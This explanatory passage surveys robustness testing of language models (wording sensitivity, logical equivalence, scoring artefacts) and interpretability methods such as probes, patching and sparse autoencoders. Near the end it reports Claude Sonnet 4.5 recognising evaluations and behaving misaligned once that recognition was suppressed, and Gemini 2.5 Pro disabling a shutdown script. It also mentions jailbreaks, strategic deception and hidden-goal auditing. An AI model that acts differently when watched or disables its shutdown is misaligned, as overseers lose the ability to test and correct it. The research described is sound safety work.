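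A fair test therefore needs controls in which a small edit changes the meaning. The tester might pair each question with a paraphrase, which should not change the answer, and a negated version, which should. The test also needs to specify the correct answer to each negated version. If any changed answer counted as a pass, a model guessing at random among four options would pass 75 per cent of these controls, although it would fail most of the paraphrase tests.

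Cho and colleagues' results give some idea of how models do on controls, where an edit should change the answer. Models failed 27 per cent of the tests that added a negation, because their answers did not change enough, and the same share of those that replaced words with their antonyms. Both rates are above the 18 per cent average for all the relations, but the comparison is rough because an automatic edit may fail to change the meaning. The model is then right to repeat its answer, but the test counts this as a failure.

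In the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) formally describe robustness as the degree to which the output "remains stable or correct" when the input varies. Under this definition, as under NIST's, a model can be robust even if its answers are wrong. The model that overlooks "not" would qualify, because its answers are stable.

### Average case, worst case and new kinds of data

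Testers can use the same set of variations to measure either average-case or worst-case robustness. For example, they might reword each question many times. Average-case robustness is then the share of all answers that are correct, which describes what an ordinary user can expect. Worst-case robustness is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording. It matters more when someone is looking for a wording that makes the model fail.

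The gap between average and worst-case performance can be large. Suppose a model answers each of 20 wordings of a question correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Its average accuracy is 98 per cent, but the probability that it gets all 20 right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67 per cent. An attacker who could try every wording would therefore find one that it gets wrong for about a third of the questions. Real errors are seldom independent, which usually makes the gap smaller, but real attackers aren't limited to 20 wordings. Kumar and Mishra distinguish attackers who can see a model's weights and use them to search for a harmful prompt from those who can only submit text and read the reply. Failing to find such a prompt doesn't prove that none exists, so tests can rarely establish worst-case robustness, though they can disprove it. The ISO wording requires a system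 to perform in "any circumstances", which reads like a worst-case requirement and would be just as hard to demonstrate.

Performance on new kinds of data is a separate matter. To measure it, a tester compares a model's results on material like its training data with its results on material from elsewhere, such as another country, profession or period. Kumar and Mishra cite models that performed consistently better on data from the United States than on data from Chile. The Chilean examples are not altered versions of original prompts, so neither invariance nor equivariance directly describes the failure. The same applies to the fall in accuracy as sums grow longer, unless the tester can derive each long sum from a short one.

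Distribution shifts come in two forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to correct answers stays the same, as when a model is given sums with more digits than those in the training data. In a concept shift, the rule itself changes, as when a new tax law changes the right answer to a question. A model that keeps giving the old answer after a concept shift is wrong, even though its behavior is stable.

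### How much wording affects accuracy

Brittlebench, a testing framework from Meta, alters the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering subjects from school science to graduate-level physics and formal logic, plus a set of programming tasks and a set of arithmetic word problems. Some edits introduce typos, delete or split words, add extra spaces, or put quotation marks around the prompt. Others add an emotional phrase or tell the model to adopt a persona. The edits also include paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

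Some of the edits are severe. By default, each word in a question has a 50 per cent chance of being targeted for typos. Another edit inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, which breaks words apart at random. Few people make this many errors when typing, although text copied from a scanned document can look similar.

The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, in per cent, for the two commercial models in the study.

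| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 |
| Common short words deleted | 74.1 | 65.6 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Emotional phrase added | 78.1 | 69.9 |
| Free paraphrase | 78.7 | 69.4 |

Claude's score hardly changed with paraphrases but fell 6.5 points with extra spaces. GPT-5's score fell 9.3 points with typos and between 4.6 and 5.7 points with the three kinds of paraphrase. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it could do. The losses also varied a lot between benchmarks. The 95 per cent interval is about 4 to 17 points for GPT-5's loss from typos and about 4 to 10 for Claude's largest loss, so it isn't certain which of the two was more stable. Both companies have since released stronger models.

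Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may have done little harm to most models because GPT-4o tidied up the questions as it rewrote them. Paraphrases by hurried human users might do more harm.

Open models varied more. Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points and that of the larger Qwen3 32B by 4.6. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its leaderboard rank. Two edits together usually did more harm than one. On one benchmark, some pairs of edits cut the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by as much as 45 per cent, and the result depended on which edit came first.

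### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. They score each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, then split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question.

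The first part is large when a model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another.

Take two questions in two wordings each:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The questions' averages are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Adding 0.0625 and 0.125 gives 0.1875, the variance of all four scores. Wording accounts for 0.125 of that, or two thirds.

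In the study, wording accounted for more than 25 per cent of the variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These shares do not measure how often a model fails. If a model answers 100 questions in two wordings each and makes one mistake in the 200 answers, the total variance is 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.004975. The variance within questions is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025, so wording accounts for just over half of the total. The model is 99.5 per cent accurate, but its share looks as bad as that of a much weaker model. Romanou and colleagues make the related point that once most models can answer most of a benchmark's questions, sensitivity to wording becomes the main remaining difference between them.

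The shares are also upper limits. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so any variation due to chance counts as variation due to wording. Claude ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, but the researchers could not measure what remained. The shares also depend on the choice of edits, since harsher edits would have raised them for every model.

Asking a model to reason in writing before answering helped only slightly when Romanou and colleagues tried it with Claude Opus 4.5 on three of the most damaging edits. On average, the edits lowered its score by 2.8 points without written reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. A second model rated the reasoning lower when the question contained errors, so the edits seem to have disrupted the reasoning as well.

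### Logical equivalence and "agents"

Typos test how well a model copes with damaged text. Logic allows a cleaner test of whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, because a proof can establish that two statements are equivalent. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) took reasoning problems that came with a translation into formal logic, rewrote the formulas using laws that preserve truth, then used a language model to turn the results back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". This avoids a common fault of word substitution, which is that the new word can change the meaning. If "My car has four wheels" becomes "My vehicle has four wheels", it no longer follows that the speaker owns a car.

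The models had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given the premises. Six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their answer between equivalent versions in 20.8 to 29.4 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues also had the correct answers, so they could separate consistency from correctness. Claude, the most consistent of the six, was right on both versions in 61 per cent of cases and gave two different answers in 21 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent it gave the same wrong answer twice, which a test of consistency alone would have counted as a pass.

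Reordering or repeating the premises caused the fewest violations, in 16 per cent of cases on average. Renaming things throughout a problem, often by replacing meaningful words with abstract labels, caused violations in 33 per cent. In one case, a model correctly labelled a conclusion about text summarisation as true, but labelled it as unknown when letters replaced the descriptive terms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on logical structure. That is plausible, although people would probably find the abstract version harder too.

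Changes to the conclusion did slightly more harm, at 34 per cent. Some of these changes are unnatural English. One adds "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion, which leaves its truth unchanged because the addition is false. A model that gets this wrong has made a logical error, but the error is weak evidence of how it would handle questions that people actually ask.

Giving the models worked examples with reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's violations from 26.8 to 18.6 per cent but slightly increased DeepSeek Chat's, from 24.7 to 26.0 per cent.

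Researchers have also begun to ask how robust agents are. Agents are systems in which a model takes a series of actions with little supervision, so misreading an instruction early on could affect every later step. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each reworded in several ways. But the models answered single prompts and used no tools, so the study doesn't show how errors build up over a long task.

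The paper's main claim is that larger models are less stable, but among the families tested, only Qwen3 supports it. Qwen3 30B stayed within a small margin of its original score in 79.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.7 per cent for the larger Qwen3 235B. The larger Hermes model stayed within the margin more often than the smaller one, at 67.1 against 50.7 per cent, although its average change in score was bigger. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable on both measures. The test used 19 problems and one random answer to each version, so even the Qwen3 result could easily be due to chance. Every model did worse when the researchers added a contrasting scenario to the problem, but they acknowledge that this edit does not strictly preserve meaning.

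### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Software usually judges whether an answer is right or whether two answers match. If an edit to the prompt changes only the format of a model's answer, the software may record a difference that no reader would care about. This almost certainly accounts for some of the sensitivity found in these studies.

Brittlebench told models to put the letter of their answer inside a special tag, and its software read only what was in the tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 per cent when it saw a few solved examples followed by a question surrounded by quotation marks. Random guessing would have scored about twice that, since most of the questions have four or five options. The most likely explanation is that many of the model's replies had no readable answer in the tag. Without the solved examples, adding the quotation marks lowered the model's score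 from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent. This is the largest loss in the main results and the source of the headline figure of about 21 per cent. Missing tags may account for much of that loss too.

Claude's results suggest the same thing. In the test of written reasoning, which excluded every question where the software could not extract an answer, the edits lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points when it did not reason in writing. In the main results, the same three kinds of edit lowered its score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. Unreadable answers may not explain the whole gap, because the two analyses seem to average over the benchmarks differently.

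The programming tasks raise a similar problem. Typos and split words reduced the success rate of Qwen3 32B from 37 to 1 per cent, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. A line containing "numbe r" will not run, even if the logic is correct. Whether such failures show a lack of robustness depends on what is being claimed. A missing tag or code that fails to run is a problem for a company that feeds the model's output straight into other software, but someone who wants to know whether the model still understands the question should not count those cases.

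Scoring by similarity of meaning can also produce errors. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to turn each free-form answer into a list of numbers, then measured how close the lists were. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms came from pairs of replies that both meant "unknown" but were scored as different. De Zarzà and colleagues scored whole solutions by their similarity to a reference text. This could give a high score to a solution with one wrong digit and a low score to a correct solution written in an unusual style.

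The objection does not explain all the violations, though. When Cho and colleagues gave models a task with only three possible labels, the software could compare answers exactly, and a manual check found no errors in the comparison. The models still broke the relations in 17 per cent of those tests, although some of the edits were faulty. Zhou and colleagues, who also used three labels, found that only five of a sample of 360 violations were due to a bad translation or a misread answer. The true number is probably higher, because people examined only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged.

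Another way to avoid the problem is to measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of using its written reply. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) did this for models with up to 4 billion parameters. The probability still differed between prompts with the same meaning, and the internal representations of those prompts tended to move further apart from layer to layer.

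## What counts as understanding a model's internal mechanism?

Robustness tests can show that typos lower a model's score, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Finding that out means understanding the mechanism, and researchers disagree about how much that requires. A reasonable minimum is being able to say which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what each contributes, and to use this account to predict something not yet observed, such as the model's answer to a new prompt or the effect of switching off one of the parts. Without such a prediction, it is hard to tell understanding from an explanation made up to fit the results.

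### Lipton's three criteria

Lipton sets a separate criterion for the whole model, for its parts and for the algorithm that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. At one multiplication a second without a break, a person would need about 250 years to produce a single token. Lipton accepts that people could disagree by several orders of magnitude about what counts as reasonable, but 250 years is beyond any reasonable limit. The obstacle is size, so a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can also be too much for a person to follow, and a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

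Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A node in a decision tree can meet this standard if it stands for, say, patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. But even a simple model can mislead. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination seems to measure the vaccine's effect, but it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. The neurons of a language model don't meet the standard, so the Anthropic team replaced them with features. Much of interpretability research is a search for components that are easier to explain.

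Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such proof for the methods that train language models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same term for a model whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Any language model with published weights would meet that definition, but this would not make the model easier to understand. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what procedure the trained model follows on a task, such as the parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add, and neither definition covers this.

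*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports a traditional definition that counts only what people can understand of a model's inner workings without further processing. This definition would exclude everything researchers know about how Haiku does addition.

### Probes and interventions

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A researcher studying how a model comes to refuse could start with a probe. They run the model on some prompts that it refuses and some that it answers, and record the activations at one layer for each prompt. Then they train a simple classifier to predict from the activations alone whether the model refused, and test it on new prompts. If the classifier does well, the layer contains information that predicts refusal.

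The model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, prompts about bombs contain violent words, and the probe may have learned to detect those words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the developer Guide Labs, cites two findings against relying on probes. Probes have recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, and they have detected features that are present in a model's token embeddings but do not affect its answers.

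Interventions test whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and stores its activations. They then run it on a harmless prompt, replace the activations at one place with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers run. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the patched activations carried something that can cause refusal. Two other common interventions are ablation, which sets activations to zero or to an average value, and steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the activations.

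Whether a component appears to matter can depend on whether researchers switch it off or copy its activity into another run. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two components is active, and a harmful prompt activates both. Switching off one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal, so a researcher who tested each this way would conclude that neither matters. But copying the activity of either one into a run on a harmless prompt would produce a refusal. If the model refused only when both were active, switching off either would stop the refusal, and copying only one would do nothing.

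Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* against calling a component "the mechanism" for a behaviour just because patching it changed the output. Such patching shows that the component is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only one that would have worked.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A researcher who patches activations has to decide which ones to patch. Sparse autoencoders are a way to find candidates without deciding in advance what to look for. They rest on the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of directions:

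x ≈ z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>.

Each direction d is a feature, and z is its strength on this input. Most of the strengths are zero. Training looks for directions and strengths that make the following quantity small, where x̂ is the sum on the right:

‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + |z<sub>2</sub>| + … + |z<sub>m</sub>|).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some designs instead fix how many features may be active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

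The autoencoder's features come without labels to explain what they mean. There are tens of thousands of them, too many to go through by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some passages on which a feature is highly active and ask it to write a label.

Researchers usually study how parts work together in a circuit much as the Anthropic team did for 36 + 59. They estimate how much each part contributes to a behaviour, discard the minor parts and test the rest with interventions. A successful test shows that the circuit matters on the prompts they tried, but other prompts may involve different parts.

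### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to grade claims about mechanisms. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate each rung with an example about refusal.

On the rung of association, the question is whether certain activations go together with refusal. If y is whether the model refuses and h is the activations at some layer, the finding has the form

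p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both the layer's activations (h) and whether the model refuses (y).

On the rung of intervention, the researcher sets the activations to some value h̃ and checks whether the rate of refusal changes, comparing

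p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y).

The "do" means the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. A difference shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show whether the model normally refuses this way, or whether the change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

The counterfactual rung concerns individual cases. Suppose a jailbreak prompt x<sub>0</sub> has made the model give harmful instructions. The researcher wants to find replacement activations h̃ that would have made the model refuse the same prompt, so that y<sub>h←h̃</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) is a refusal.

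An average effect doesn't show how an intervention changed the model's response to each prompt. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 20 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 of the original refusals into answers.

A researcher can run a model again on the same prompt with the same random choices and different activations, unlike a doctor, who can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for claims about the result of such a rerun. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. Testing "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires deciding which activations represent recognising harm and which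 others should stay fixed when those change. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

| Method | Rung | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | Someone can decode the concept from these activations | Whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Association | A few directions at a time reproduce most of the activations | Whether other directions would do as well |
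| Automatic label | Association | The label predicts when the feature is active | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Patching or steering | Intervention | Changing this part changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether the part is necessary |
| Circuit tested by ablation | Intervention | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether it is the only such circuit |

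In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half used language that a reader could take as a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers patched some activations and reported that the activations "encode" a concept. Joshi and colleagues judged the strength of a claim mostly by its verbs, so some of the gap between wording and evidence may reflect the field's writing habits.

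### When the evidence fits several mechanisms

Even evidence from the right rung may fit more than one mechanism. An answer is identifiable if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so nobody could tell them apart without a magnet.

Accurate reconstruction leaves the features of an autoencoder unidentified. Suppose that a layer represents the amount of speech in a recording along a direction d<sub>1</sub> and the amount of music along d<sub>2</sub>. A recording with speech at 3 and music at 1 gives 3d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>. Another autoencoder might use the sum of the two amounts, 4, and their difference, 2, with the directions (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>)/2 and (d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)/2. Its reconstruction is

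4(d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 2(d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)/2 = 3d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>,

which is identical. The preference for few active features helps here, because a recording with speech alone needs one feature in the first description and two in the second. It only helps if the data includes such recordings. If speech and music always rise and fall together, nothing in the data separates them. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore check whether their data varies enough to tell the concepts apart, and that a low training loss can't settle the matter.

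Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features by making artificial activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct level of activity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations, but one of those three found only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a match when the cosine similarity was above 0.8. The fourth design, which strictly limits the number of active features for every input, found 99.9 per cent of the features.

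In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs then accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but the best found 43 per cent of the features and the others found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A method that finds mostly common features would be of little use to a safety researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour. Nobody knows the true features of real activations, or whether they have any, so real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than these.

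### Good labels for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automatic labels would score worse on a model that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with random noise whose mean and variance matched those of the trained weights. The third was made in a similar way but kept the trained embeddings. All three predict text very poorly.

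They also ran a control in which the model was trained but each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the activations had no stable connection with the words.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and predicted, from the label alone, whether those tokens had activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores distinguished trained from random models somewhat better when the models were small.

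Most features of the random models were simple. For example, one feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. Its label began with nouns for people who train others, then added units of measurement and abbreviations. A random network can produce such features because it turns the same token into similar numbers each time, and most words are rare enough that they already look like sparse features.

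To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activity spreads over tokens, using the entropy H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of activity on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their labels well.

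So the experiment undermines the average label score as evidence of learning but, as Heap and colleagues note, it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. It also shows why a comparison with a random model is worthwhile.

In a related test, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder, for example by fixing its directions at random values. The restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features picked out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored about the same as ordinary ones on using features to edit specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

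One of the restrictions was a weaker test than the versions with completely frozen parts. It let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, which is less strict than it sounds. Because 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1, such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version could still learn a lot.

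### Judging an explanation by its causes or by its uses

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues for a demanding standard for explanations in interpretability. An explanation must be about the model itself, not a larger system that contains it. It must also refer to things that really exist in the model, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be open to refutation.

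Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A program that adds by carrying the 1 would be behaviourally faithful for 36 + 59, because it gives the same answer as Haiku, but its steps would not match the paths Haiku uses to estimate the sum's rough size and find its last digit. The model's own weights would be perfectly faithful in both senses, so they also want an explanation to compress what it describes into something a person can grasp.

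They adopt a similarly strict test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. For refusal, evidence of misrepresentation could come from patching activations from a harmful request into a harmless one and finding that the model treats the harmless request as harmful. A probe alone can show only that the activations carry the information.

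Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model contains a single ideal explanation, which researchers try to approach. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious and think that evidence can only narrow the candidates to a set that no available test can distinguish between. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the weights and the input determine every activation but not the best way to divide the activations into features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purpose and the precision they need. For example, guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a more precise explanation than roughly steering it does.

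In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. It now picks a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and uses whatever method works, starting with the simplest. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It came to regret this because nobody knew what a given improvement in reconstruction was useful for. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

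*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk on why Nanda's team changed course, takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also very good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Nanda cited this case because simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

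Researchers sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, and the model always complied. This is a good explanation of the behaviour, supported by an intervention, but it reveals little about the internal mechanism.

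Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass that task but fail on the real problem. The DeepMind team shares this worry, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie, and so would miss strategic deception. The pragmatic view is more persuasive as advice about what to work on than as an account of understanding. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet's activations exposed a fault in the tests, but this did not require anyone to know how Sonnet recognises a test.

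Some of the team's preferred tasks measure understanding. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. To succeed, they must learn something true about the model that they couldn't have known beforehand.

### Building interpretability in

Rudin advised using models that people can follow from the start. Madsen and colleagues try to apply part of this advice to language models, on the grounds that ordinary training doesn't optimise for activations organised in ways that people can read. Their model, Steerling-8B, is meant to let a user find out which words in the prompt affected an output, which concepts contributed to it and which training texts resemble it, though resemblance doesn't show that a text caused the output.

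They set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must be part of the calculation that produces the output. The explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes those variables. The changes must be of a kind the model encountered in training, because otherwise its response may be meaningless. The human-readable labels must be accurate. The labelled variables must account for a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported.

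Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts between the main body of the transformer and the step that scores possible tokens. The score for a token y is a sum,

ℓ<sub>y</sub> = φ<sub>1</sub>(y) + φ<sub>2</sub>(y) + … + φ<sub>n</sub>(y) + ρ(y),

where φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't explain. Suppose that "fever" scores 5, with 3 from a concept for medicine, 1.5 from other concepts and 0.5 unexplained. Removing the medicine concept lowers the score to exactly 2, because this step only adds. To judge the effect of a word in the prompt, the user can replace it with a mask. Steerling learned by filling in masked words, so a missing word is something it has seen before.

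To create the concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained another model to label the full training text. Nine people then looked at lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names fitted the word lists about as well as, or better than, names written by people. This supports the names as descriptions of groups of texts, but it does not establish that a variable inside Steerling carries only the information its name describes. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender.

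Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling would probably have scored lower anyway because it had less training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable. Guide Labs tested that effect more directly by training a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved as the models got bigger. These results are encouraging, but they come from the model's own developer and from models much smaller than the leading ones.

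The explanation also covers only the last step. A user can learn that the medicine concept raised the score of "fever", but the transformer below the concept layer, which identified the passage as being about medicine, is as hard to follow as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

### Concepts that humans lack

All these approaches assume that people can grasp the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to the model's calculations but people cannot understand it, however well someone explains it. They conjecture that models contain few or no important alien concepts. They also give a weaker version, that people can understand most of what matters. They don't argue for either version, but note that if even the weaker one is false, researchers may have to give up on explaining these models.

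A concept can be understandable even if it has no name. English has no word for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", yet anyone can understand Haiku's feature for it once someone has charted when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues mention research in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts extracted from a chess program. Because people can learn new concepts and invent words for them, their current vocabulary is a poor guide to what they could learn to understand.

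A harder case would be a feature whose effects researchers can predict and control, although nobody can describe what it responds to except by listing every case. That control would be useful. By the minimum standard of saying what each part contributes and predicting something new, researchers would understand the feature's effect on later parts of the model but not what activates it, so they would only partly understand a circuit that relied on it.

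Researchers can also fail to notice that a concept is unfamiliar. A language model asked to label a feature will nearly always produce something fluent, as it did for "trainers" in an untrained network, and people readily see familiar ideas in patterns that don't contain them. Building concepts into the model from the start doesn't remove this risk, because a library drawn from human descriptions of text has no entry for an unfamiliar concept. In Steerling, such a concept's influence would appear in the unexplained remainder or leak into a named concept, where researchers would miss it because of the name.

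## What makes a model's behaviour explainable?

Most people who ask why a language model gave an answer want an account in human terms, not a circuit diagram. Such an account can be useless to the person who hears it, wrong about the model, or both. Judging whether it is useful requires knowing what people want from explanations, while checking whether it is accurate requires comparing it with what the model does.

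### What people expect of an explanation

Suppose a gas company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into urgent and routine, and the model marks this one as urgent: "I can smell gas in my kitchen!! Please send someone." If a manager asks why, the meaning of the question depends on the alternative the manager has in mind, which Miller calls the foil. The manager might want to know why the model marked the email urgent rather than routine, or why it marked this email urgent but not yesterday's email from the same customer. The two questions can have different answers.

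Knowing the foil makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes that to answer a contrastive question, the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases. If yesterday's email was identical except for the exclamation marks, the explainer can point to those without knowing everything else that affected the decision.

Miller also reports that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. A manager told that nine in ten emails like this one are urgent will still wonder what makes them urgent. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) includes the audience in its definition of explainable AI, so a system can be explainable to one group but not to another. A developer looking for a fault may need a score for every word in the prompt, while a patient using a diagnostic chatbot may do better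 with an analogy. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

People want one or two causes for a model's behaviour, so a good explanation leaves out most of what happened inside the model. Researchers disagree about which omissions make an explanation misleading.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

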